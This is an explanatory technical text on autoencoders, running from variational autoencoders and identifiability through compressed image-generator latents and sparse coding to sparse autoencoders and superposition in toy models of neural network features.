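An ordinary autoencoder does not pay for the precision of its latents. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, makes precision costly by adding noise to the code. For each input, the encoder computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every latent. The latent that reaches the decoder is

$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i,$$

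where $\epsilon_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Digits much smaller than $\sigma_i$ are useless to the decoder. Because the noise enters as a separate input, gradients can still flow through $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ to the encoder's weights.

Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data:

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

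Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of noisy codes that the encoder produces for input $x$. The first term measures how probable the decoder makes the input, averaged over those codes. If the decoder assumes Gaussian errors of variance $v$, this term is a weighted squared error, $-\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2/(2v)$, plus a constant.

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares the codes for this input with a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian for every latent. The cost of one latent is then

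$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right),$$

and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, because it is pure noise and carries no information about the input. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 costs 3.3 bits, and halving the noise to 0.05 raises the price to 4.3. If a latent would reduce the error by less than it costs, training tends to turn it back into free noise. Averaged over the data, the total cost is at least as large as the information that the code carries about the input.

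The objective therefore adds a distortion to a rate. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) analyzes it in these terms and recommends reporting the two separately, since models with the same total can behave very differently. One may reconstruct well using many bits, while another makes almost no use of its code. A weight on the KL term, usually written β, sets how much additional reconstruction error is acceptable for each bit saved.

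Image generators usually set this weight several orders of magnitude below 1, because a weight of 1 would ruin their reconstructions. *Generative modelling in latent space* argues that the term then does little more than suppress outliers and keep the latents on a reasonable scale. Many networks called variational autoencoders are thus close to ordinary autoencoders, and their codes are limited mostly by their width and by what the encoder can learn.

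### Whether the latents mean anything

Researchers hoped that a suitable nonlinear bottleneck would also produce a disentangled code, in which each latent follows a separate cause behind the data, such as an object's size or colour. But nonlinear codes have the same problem as linear ones. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that rotating a standard Gaussian prior leaves it unchanged, so a decoder that undoes the rotation generates exactly the same data from differently mixed latents.

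Assuming non-Gaussian causes, which solves the problem for linear mixing, does not help once the mixing can be nonlinear. Take any independent causes that vary continuously and mix them as follows:

1. Stretch each cause by a function of its own, chosen so that the result has a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Rotate the resulting vector, so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
3. Undo the stretching, coordinate by coordinate.

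The new latents are independent and have exactly the same distribution as the original causes, but each latent depends on all the causes. A decoder that reverses the three steps produces the same data as before.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent causes with a probability density. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained similar results for nonlinear independent component analysis in 1999. No method can tell these alternatives apart from the data alone, however many examples it has. A method can still succeed if the data have further structure that it happens to favour, so Locatello and colleagues also tested how existing methods performed in practice.

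They trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven image datasets with known causes. They ran each variant at six penalty strengths from 50 random starting points. On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random seed. The reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did little to identify the good runs. The datasets were simple and the range of settings was fixed in advance, so better settings may exist, but a user who didn't know the true causes would have had no reliable way to find them.

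Later work restores identifiability by adding assumptions or information. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, use a second observed variable, such as the time of each measurement. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and time from pairs with the times shuffled. Khemakhem and colleagues build the extra variable into the prior of a variational autoencoder. Suppose the first cause varies widely in summer and barely in winter, while the second does the opposite. A rotation that preserves the summer distribution can at most swap or flip the causes, whereas any rotation preserves a single round Gaussian. With enough variation of this kind, the causes are identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

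Labels are not always necessary. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the codes form several Gaussian clusters and that the decoder is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) extends this approach to decoders that have jumps or map several codes to the same output. Two clusters are generally enough, whereas the earlier methods need more than 20 labelled groups for ten Gaussian latents. The code is then determined up to one linear map and a shift. Determining it up to only order, scale and shift also requires the latents to be independent within each cluster. All these theorems assume that the model fits the true distribution exactly, which finite data and imperfect training can only approximate, and no theorem can show that a real dataset meets the assumptions.

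### Compressed codes in current generators

Narrow codes are still widely used where the individual latents don't need to be interpretable. Neural audio codecs, for example, replace each code vector with the nearest entry in a learned list and transmit only its index. An index into a list of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so a codec that sends eight indices 75 times a second uses 6,000 bits per second. Uncompressed sound at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample uses 384,000 bits per second.

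Most image generators also work on compressed codes. Developers first train an autoencoder, then train a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into data step by step, to produce new codes that the decoder turns into images. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a 256 by 256 pixel image, which has 196,608 colour values, into 4,096 numbers. Training on squared error alone would give blurry pictures, because fine texture contributes little to the variance, so developers add losses that penalize visible differences and unrealistic outputs. The codes also have to be easy for the diffusion model to learn. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, a compressor that removed all redundancy would leave the generator with no structure to exploit.

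Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, abandoned the bottleneck. Their encoder was DINOv2, a network already trained to recognize the content of images. They froze its weights and trained only a decoder. The code has 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total, as many as the image has colour values. A linear classifier could name the object in the picture from this code 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent from Stable Diffusion's code.

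Standard diffusion models did badly on the wide code at first. Zheng and colleagues proved that if a model's internal width $d$ is smaller than the code vectors' width $n$, its loss cannot fall below the sum of the $n - d$ smallest eigenvalues of its target's covariance. Principal component analysis gives the same kind of limit for a linear bottleneck. The diffusion model's limit applies even when the images themselves vary in few ways, because the added noise varies in every dimension. When a model of width 384 learned a single image encoded as 768-number vectors, the predicted minimum loss was 0.5 and the measured loss was 0.52.

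After they widened the model and adjusted the noise, generation improved greatly. They measured it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The wide code scored 4.28, while Stable Diffusion's code scored 7.13. Raw pixels, cut into patches of 768 numbers each, did much worse at 51.09, so width alone did not explain the gain.

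Black Forest Labs (2025), which develops the FLUX image generators, instead retrained its compressed code for FLUX.2, making it wider and aligning it with pretrained representations. Black Forest Labs then compared four codes, tuning the noise settings for each:

| Code | Numbers per image | Reconstruction (dB, higher is better) | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 4,096 | 25.1 | 7.73 |
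| FLUX.1 | 16,384 | 31.1 | 10.13 |
| FLUX.2 | 32,768 | 31.5 | 3.70 |
| Representation autoencoder | 196,608 | 18.8 | 3.10 |

DINOv2's code, the widest, gave the least faithful reconstructions. Its squared pixel error was roughly four times that of Stable Diffusion's code, which has 1/48 as many numbers. DINOv2 was not trained to keep exact pixel values, and its code lost many of them despite having ample room. Zheng and colleagues had reported better reconstruction than Stable Diffusion's, but they measured it by FID, which gives good scores to realistic pictures even when they differ from the originals, a problem for photo editing.

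Wide codes also work for generating images from text. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, found that models trained at least four times as fast on a wide code as on FLUX's compressed code, as measured by two standard tests. The wide code reconstructed images less well, especially images of text. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) greatly improves reconstruction by combining the outputs of all the encoder's layers rather than taking only the last.

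Other researchers have returned to a bottleneck. *SPAE* (2026) compresses the wide pretrained code into a narrow one for the diffusion model, then expands it again before decoding. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) reports that tuning a pretrained encoder for better reconstruction concentrates the code's variation in fewer effective dimensions, and that standard diffusion training then works poorly on the resulting code. Training the diffusion model to predict the clean code directly gave better images.

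## Codes wider than the input

When a code has at least as many latents as the input has numbers, it is useful only if some constraint other than width prevents the autoencoder from copying its input.

### Weights that copy

A linear autoencoder with $m = n$ can copy its input if both weight matrices are the identity matrix $I$ and both biases are zero. Then $z = x$ and $\hat{x} = x$, so the loss is zero on any input, including random noise. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, note that any invertible encoder also achieves zero loss if the decoder is its inverse, so the code can also be an arbitrarily scrambled version of the input.

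A ReLU encoder loses negative numbers, but with $2n$ latents it can give each input value one latent for its positive part and one for its negative part:

$$x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The input (2, −1) becomes the code (2, 0, 0, 1), and the decoder recovers the input by subtracting the second number in each pair from the first. Any further latents can stay at zero. At least half of this code is always zero, but it still copies the input exactly, so a limit on active latents has to be well below $n$ to have any effect.

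Vincent and colleagues show that minimizing reconstruction error maximizes a lower bound on the information that the code carries about the input. A code that copies the input carries all of that information, so minimizing reconstruction error alone does not require the autoencoder to learn any structure in the data.

### Corrupting the input

A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged input and has to output the undamaged original. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) introduced a version in which a fixed share of the input values, chosen at random each time, is set to zero during training. A network that copied its input would copy these zeros too and fail to restore the original.

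Denoising forces the code to capture dependencies between input values. Suppose an input consists of two equal numbers, $(t, t)$, and training always sets one of them to zero. Copying the damaged input gives a squared error of $t^2$. A latent that adds the two damaged values equals $t$, so a decoder that outputs it twice makes no error. If the two numbers were instead independent with mean zero, the surviving one would give no information about the missing one, and copying would be best.

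Geometrically, real data can be pictured as lying near a manifold, with corruption moving points off it. The network learns to move them back, taking larger steps for points that are farther away. Vincent and colleagues found in 2010 that denoising autoencoders trained on patches of natural images learned edge detectors, while ordinary autoencoders did not. Denoising autoencoders trained on handwritten digits learned detectors for pen strokes.

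### Penalizing sensitivity

A contractive autoencoder adds a penalty on how strongly the code reacts to small changes in the input:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} \right)^2 .$$

A constant code would reduce the penalty to zero but make reconstruction impossible. The best compromise is a code that responds only to the kinds of change that occur in the data. For points on a circle, the code would change as a point moves around the circle but not as it moves towards or away from the centre. Denoising with a small amount of Gaussian noise has a similar effect, but it stabilizes the output rather than the code.

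The penalty must be paired with a constraint on the weights, because dividing a linear encoder's weights by 10 and multiplying the decoder's by 10 cuts the penalty to a hundredth without changing any output. A common choice is to make the decoder's weight matrix the transpose of the encoder's. In a linear network the penalty then amounts to weight decay, which drops the directions in which the data vary least.

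Neither denoising nor the contractive penalty limits how many latents respond to an input. If all of them respond, changing one aspect of the input can change the whole code. Vincent and colleagues give this entanglement as a reason to prefer sparse codes.

### Sparse coding of natural images

Sparse coding describes each input with a few elements from a large dictionary. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used it to explain the behaviour of simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which respond to edges of a particular orientation at a particular place. They modelled an image patch $x$ as a weighted sum of patterns $d_i$ and minimized

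$$E = \Big\lVert x - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{z_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the code, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ the scale. For $S(u)$ they tried $|u|$, $\log(1+u^2)$ and $-e^{-u^2}$, with similar results. Unlike $u^2$, all three give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in one latent than when it is spread over several.

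This matters most when the dictionary is overcomplete, because many codes then reproduce the same input. Take a dictionary of three directions in the plane, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the input (0.6, 0.8). Each of these codes reconstructs it exactly:

| Code | Active latents | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
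| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Of all exact codes, (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares but uses the whole dictionary, while the code with a single active latent has the smallest sum of absolute values. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, explain that with a penalty on squares, the best code is a linear function of the input. With a penalty on absolute values, some latents drop out altogether, and which ones drop out depends on the input, so the code is nonlinear even though the decoder is linear. Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) suggests that this selection might explain weak nonlinearities in the responses of real simple cells.

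Training alternates between updating the code and updating the dictionary. For each patch, the algorithm adjusts the latents until $E$ stops falling. Active patterns suppress others that overlap with them, so the best match tends to stay active. The algorithm then moves each pattern $d_i$ slightly in the direction $z_i (x - \hat{x})$, so only active patterns change, and they move towards the part of the patch missing from the current reconstruction.

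Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. Nearly all the patterns became short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale. At a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the variance, the latents had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for random patterns, which means they were much more sharply peaked around zero. In tests on artificial images built from known sparse patterns, the algorithm recovered the patterns even when they were not at right angles to one another.

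Edges emerged because they can describe photographs using few latents. The principal components of image patches are wavelike patterns that cover the whole patch, and many of them must be precisely aligned to reproduce one sharp edge. A single latent can reproduce the edge if its pattern has the same shape. Principal component analysis cannot find these edge-shaped patterns because it uses only the covariance. When Olshausen and Field scrambled the alignment of the waves in their images, which destroys edges but leaves the covariance unchanged, the principal components looked the same.

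Sparsity, rather than the width of the dictionary, produced the localized edges. In 2009 Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, filtered their images so that a patch of 256 pixels had only about 100 independent dimensions. A dictionary of 100 patterns was therefore not overcomplete, but it already consisted of localized edges. On average, 20 of its latents were active at once.

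Olshausen and colleagues tried dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, with between 1 and 10 per cent of latents active. As they increased the width or the sparsity, the patterns became more varied and split into families. The widest and sparsest dictionary, with 1,024 patterns, contained long ridges, round spots and gratings. Ridges suit contours, and spots may suit corners and the ends of lines. A wide dictionary can include such specialized patterns because most of them stay inactive for any given patch.

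### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding has a decoder but no encoder, so it has to solve a new optimization problem for each input. That is slow for the billions of activations that interpretability researchers collect. A sparse autoencoder instead learns an encoder that computes the code in one pass. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which for an activation $h$ is

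$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d,$$

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary. A negative bias in $b_e$ raises the threshold that a latent's weighted sum must exceed for the latent to be nonzero. The last term, the sum of absolute values, is the L1 penalty.

Like the contractive penalty, the L1 penalty can be lowered just by rescaling. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder column halves the L1 penalty without changing the output. Training therefore has to control the length of the columns, for instance by fixing it at 1. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths of their patterns for a similar reason.

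The L1 penalty also distorts the values of the latents that remain active. Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength 1, and the matching latent has the value $a$. If the penalty has weight $c$, training minimizes

$$(1-a)^2 + ca .$$

The derivative is $-2(1-a) + c$, which is zero at $a = 1 - c/2$. With $c = 0.2$, the latent settles at 0.9, and the reconstruction is 10 per cent too small. A feature of strength $s$ gives $a = s - c/2$, so strong and weak features lose the same amount. A feature of strength 0.3 loses a third of its value. Because the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, it sets features below 0.1 to exactly zero. A squared penalty, $(1-a)^2 + ca^2$, gives $a = 1/(1+c)$, which is never zero.

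TopK, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013, dispenses with the penalty:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h - b_d)\big), \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 .$$

The TopK activation function keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the values (0.2, 1.5, −0.3, 0.9) become (0, 1.5, 0, 0.9). No penalty shrinks the remaining values, and researchers can choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$.

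Gao and colleagues measured the shrinkage in trained autoencoders. For each input, they kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then recalculated those latents' values to minimize the reconstruction error. In ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the values rose on average, while in TopK autoencoders they shifted less and in no consistent direction. The corrected values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of autoencoder, so shrinkage cannot be the only disadvantage of L1 autoencoders.

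One drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, however simple or complicated the activation. Wide sparse autoencoders of either kind can also have many dead latents, which have stopped activating and so receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

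### How much a sparse code can hold

Suppose a TopK autoencoder has 16,384 latents and keeps 32 of them. The number of bits needed to specify which 32 are active is

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{32} \approx 330 .$$

Storing each of the 32 values to 7 bits adds 224, for a total of 554 bits. The choice of latents carries more information than their values do. Widening the code adds little, whereas allowing more active latents adds a lot:

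| Latents | Active at once | Bits to specify the active set |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 330 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 362 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 600 |

A sparse autoencoder removes the bottleneck on width but keeps one on the number of active latents. The outputs of a linear autoencoder with 32 latents all lie in a single 32-dimensional subspace. A sparse autoencoder with 32 active latents also builds each output from 32 directions, but it can use a different set of directions for each input.

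Width still matters, because each doubling adds about one bit per active latent. Gao and colleagues warn that this makes it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across widths. An infinitely wide dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation, so one active latent would give a perfect reconstruction without revealing any structure. Low error with few active latents is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found any structure.

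### Sparse codes as short descriptions

Counting bits is one way to penalize a code's width as well as its activity. In Lewicki and Olshausen's formulation, the L1 penalty corresponds to an assumed probability distribution over each latent's values, with values near zero the most probable. By Shannon's coding theorem, the more probable a model makes the data, the fewer bits it takes to store them, so fitting a dictionary to images amounts to looking for their shortest description. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) showed that an overcomplete dictionary can match the distribution of the data more closely and so encode them more efficiently.

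Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending activations to a friend in two parts: the codes, and the decoder that turns the codes back into approximate activations. If $s$ latents are active out of $m$, and each value takes $B$ bits, one activation costs at most about

$$s\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits. The decoder itself has to be sent only once, so for a dictionary of fixed size its cost per activation becomes negligible as the dataset grows.

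Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 whose activations have 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending all 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. They calculated that this would take 13,993 bits, but they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the sparse autoencoder.

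The comparison with the dense activations is between codes of different accuracy. The sparse autoencoder explains only 93 per cent of the variance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, while 7 bits per number is far more precise. By the rate–distortion formula, a dense code with the same 7 per cent error needs at most about 1,470 bits in theory, and fewer if some directions vary more than others. The sparse count is also too high, because it includes about 300 bits for the order of the active latents, which carries no information. The example therefore does not show whether the sparse code is shorter than a good dense code of equal accuracy.

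Description length is more useful for choosing between dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different widths on handwritten digits, with about the same reconstruction error. Narrow autoencoders with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones with few active latents learned patterns close to whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its dictionary consisted of pen strokes that several digits could share.

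The same measure helps decide when a feature deserves its own latent. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. An autoencoder can use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent code always has fewer active latents on average, but it is not always shorter:

| Code | Active on average, A and B independent | Bits | Active on average, both present in 8% of inputs | Bits |
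|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Only A; only B; both | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

An extra latent for A and B occurring together shortens the description if they usually co-occur, but lengthens it if they are independent. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour the extra latent in both cases, which may be one reason why wide sparse autoencoders split features into many narrow variants.

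A short description can be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. A linear decoder makes this possible for the reconstruction because each active latent contributes its own vector, regardless of the other latents. The activations determine whether such a code can also be short. Ayonrinde and colleagues hypothesize that the compression works because the underlying features are themselves sparse.

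## Why activations may hold more features than dimensions

A sparse code can give a short description of a language model's activations only if each activation itself consists of a few parts from a much larger stock. The case for unpacking activations rests on three premises:

1. The network represents each feature of its input as a direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.
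2. Only a few features are active for any one token.
3. There are more features than the activation has dimensions.

In symbols, with $x_i$ as the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ as its direction and $F$ as the number of features,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{F} x_i w_i .$$

If the first premise failed, a dictionary of single directions would be the wrong way to describe activations. If the second failed, many combinations of features could explain the same activation equally well. If only the third failed, a code as wide as the activation would be enough, and independent component analysis might find it.

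The word "feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes a chemical pattern that a protein-folding network discovers before any chemist does. The third, which they prefer, counts any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, nobody can count the features of a real network just by inspecting it.

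### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to that vector. Part of each layer is a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes the stream as input and computes the values of several thousand neurons. Each neuron then adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's value (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

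Researchers train sparse autoencoders on the neuron values inside an MLP and on the residual stream between layers. In an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate every vector in it, apply the opposite rotation to the weights that take it as input, and get a model with identical outputs, just as one can mix the latents of a linear autoencoder. So it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron responds to, but there is no reason to expect the 1,000th number in the residual stream to mean anything.

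### Features as directions

The first premise is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its most famous support comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender had its own direction. Elhage and colleagues cite both this result and work that questions it.

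They also argue from the way networks compute. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. Extracting a feature stored in some other way would usually take extra layers. A feature can still be a complicated function of the input, as when the network works out from a passage's letters whether it is in French. The hypothesis is only that the network then stores the answer along a direction.

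Some representations don't fit this picture. In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. We could call each of the circle's two coordinates a feature, but neither means much without the other. We could instead use seven directions in the plane, one for each day, with only one active at a time. That would satisfy all three premises, but the code would no longer record that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

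*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites concepts that span several dimensions and quantities that vary along curves. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar structures in vision models, where the representation of a rabbit spans a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

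It is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis outright because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a nonlinear representation can be redescribed as a linear one with more exotic features, such as the cosine and sine of a weekday. The practical question is how much of an activation we can understand one direction at a time. Shi and colleagues conclude that the known exceptions limit the hypothesis but do not show how common they are.

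### Few features at a time

The second premise starts from the observation that specific properties are rare in the world. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. If a network tracks thousands of such properties, nearly all of them should be absent at any given moment.

We can count active neurons, but we can't count active features directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did the neuron count for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with many groups of MLP neurons, called experts, of which each token uses only a few. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' values to zero on every pass through the model raised its loss at predicting text by only 2.9 per cent.

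inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The larger model has 36 times as many neurons, however, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent.

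The evidence supports sparsity relative to the number of neurons, but less clearly relative to the width of the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer, while its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. If each of those neurons stood for a separate feature, there would be nearly as many active features as dimensions. But several neurons may jointly represent one feature, in which case far fewer features than neurons are active. The loss limit is also strict, and many of the weaker neurons may add only small corrections. The number of features active at once is still unknown.

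### Room for extra directions

In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, so if there are more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap. Measuring an activation along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

Interference can be slight because a high-dimensional space contains many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. For two directions of length 1, the overlap is their dot product. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, or an angle of about 89 degrees. If we allow a small fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$.

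Features are in superposition when they are stored along overlapping directions but their values can still be read. If the directions overlap so much that the values can't be recovered, the features are not in superposition. The more features are active at once, the more dimensions are needed to recover all their values.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to store features in this way. They used a small autoencoder and artificial data. The input $x$ is a list of $F$ feature values, each of which is nonzero with probability $p$, and then a random number between 0 and 1. The encoder turns the list into a vector $h$ of only $n$ numbers, which plays the part of an activation, and the decoder tries to restore the list:

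$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions $w_i$, and the decoder uses the same directions to read the features out. Training minimizes $\sum_i I_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The model is a bottleneck autoencoder whose inputs are already separate features. Because Elhage and colleagues chose the features, they could see which ones the network kept and how it arranged them.

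A network with two dimensions and five features of decreasing importance stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions also stored more features as sparsity increased. Without the ReLU, the network never kept more than the $n$ most important features, however sparse they were.

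To see why the ReLU matters, start with the linear version, whose loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2 .$$

The first sum falls when the network stores a feature at full length, and the second is the cost of interference. In a linear network, this cost is never less than the benefit of storing an extra feature. With a ReLU, if feature $i$ alone is active with value 1, its interference with feature $j$ costs

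$$I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2 .$$

A negative overlap now causes no error, because the ReLU sets the reading to zero. A negative bias can also push the reading from a small positive overlap below zero, so that the ReLU removes it too.

The pentagon needs such a bias because neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart. Suppose every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. When one feature has the value 1, its reading is exactly 1 and the other four readings are zero. But the bias makes the readings of weaker values too low. A feature with the value 0.5 gives a reading of 0.28, and any value below 0.31 gives a reading of zero, much as the L1 penalty of a sparse autoencoder removes weak features.

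This filtering is reliable only when one feature is active at a time. If each of five features is active 10 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of inputs contain at most one active feature. If each is active 20 per cent of the time, the figure drops to 74 per cent.

### Two features on one line

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues work it out for independent features that are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second −1, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. The decoder reconstructs the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

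| Features | $h$ | Reading | Probability if $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 81% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 9% |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 9% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1% |

The reading is wrong only when both features are active. That happens with probability $p^2$, and each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the fraction of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

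This comes to 89 per cent for $p = 0.1$ and 99 per cent for $p = 0.01$.

No linear readout can do nearly as well. The best linear estimate of the first feature is $h/2$ plus a constant. This contains half of the first feature minus half of the second, and the two halves have equal variance, so the estimate explains exactly 50 per cent of the first feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear classifier's poor performance at detecting a property is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks that property.

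The network could instead store only the first feature and always guess the mean of the second, with a total squared error of $p(1-p)$. Storing both gives an error of $2p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below one third. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.09 for storing one feature and 0.02 for storing both. Elhage and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt switch when they trained networks with two features and one dimension. As the features became sparser, the best weights jumped from dropping one feature to storing the pair in opposite directions.

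A comment published with their work reports that, in a version of the network without biases, both weights can also settle near 0.71 when both features are important and often active. $h$ then measures the sum of the features. A linear autoencoder with one latent combined two hidden causes in the same way.

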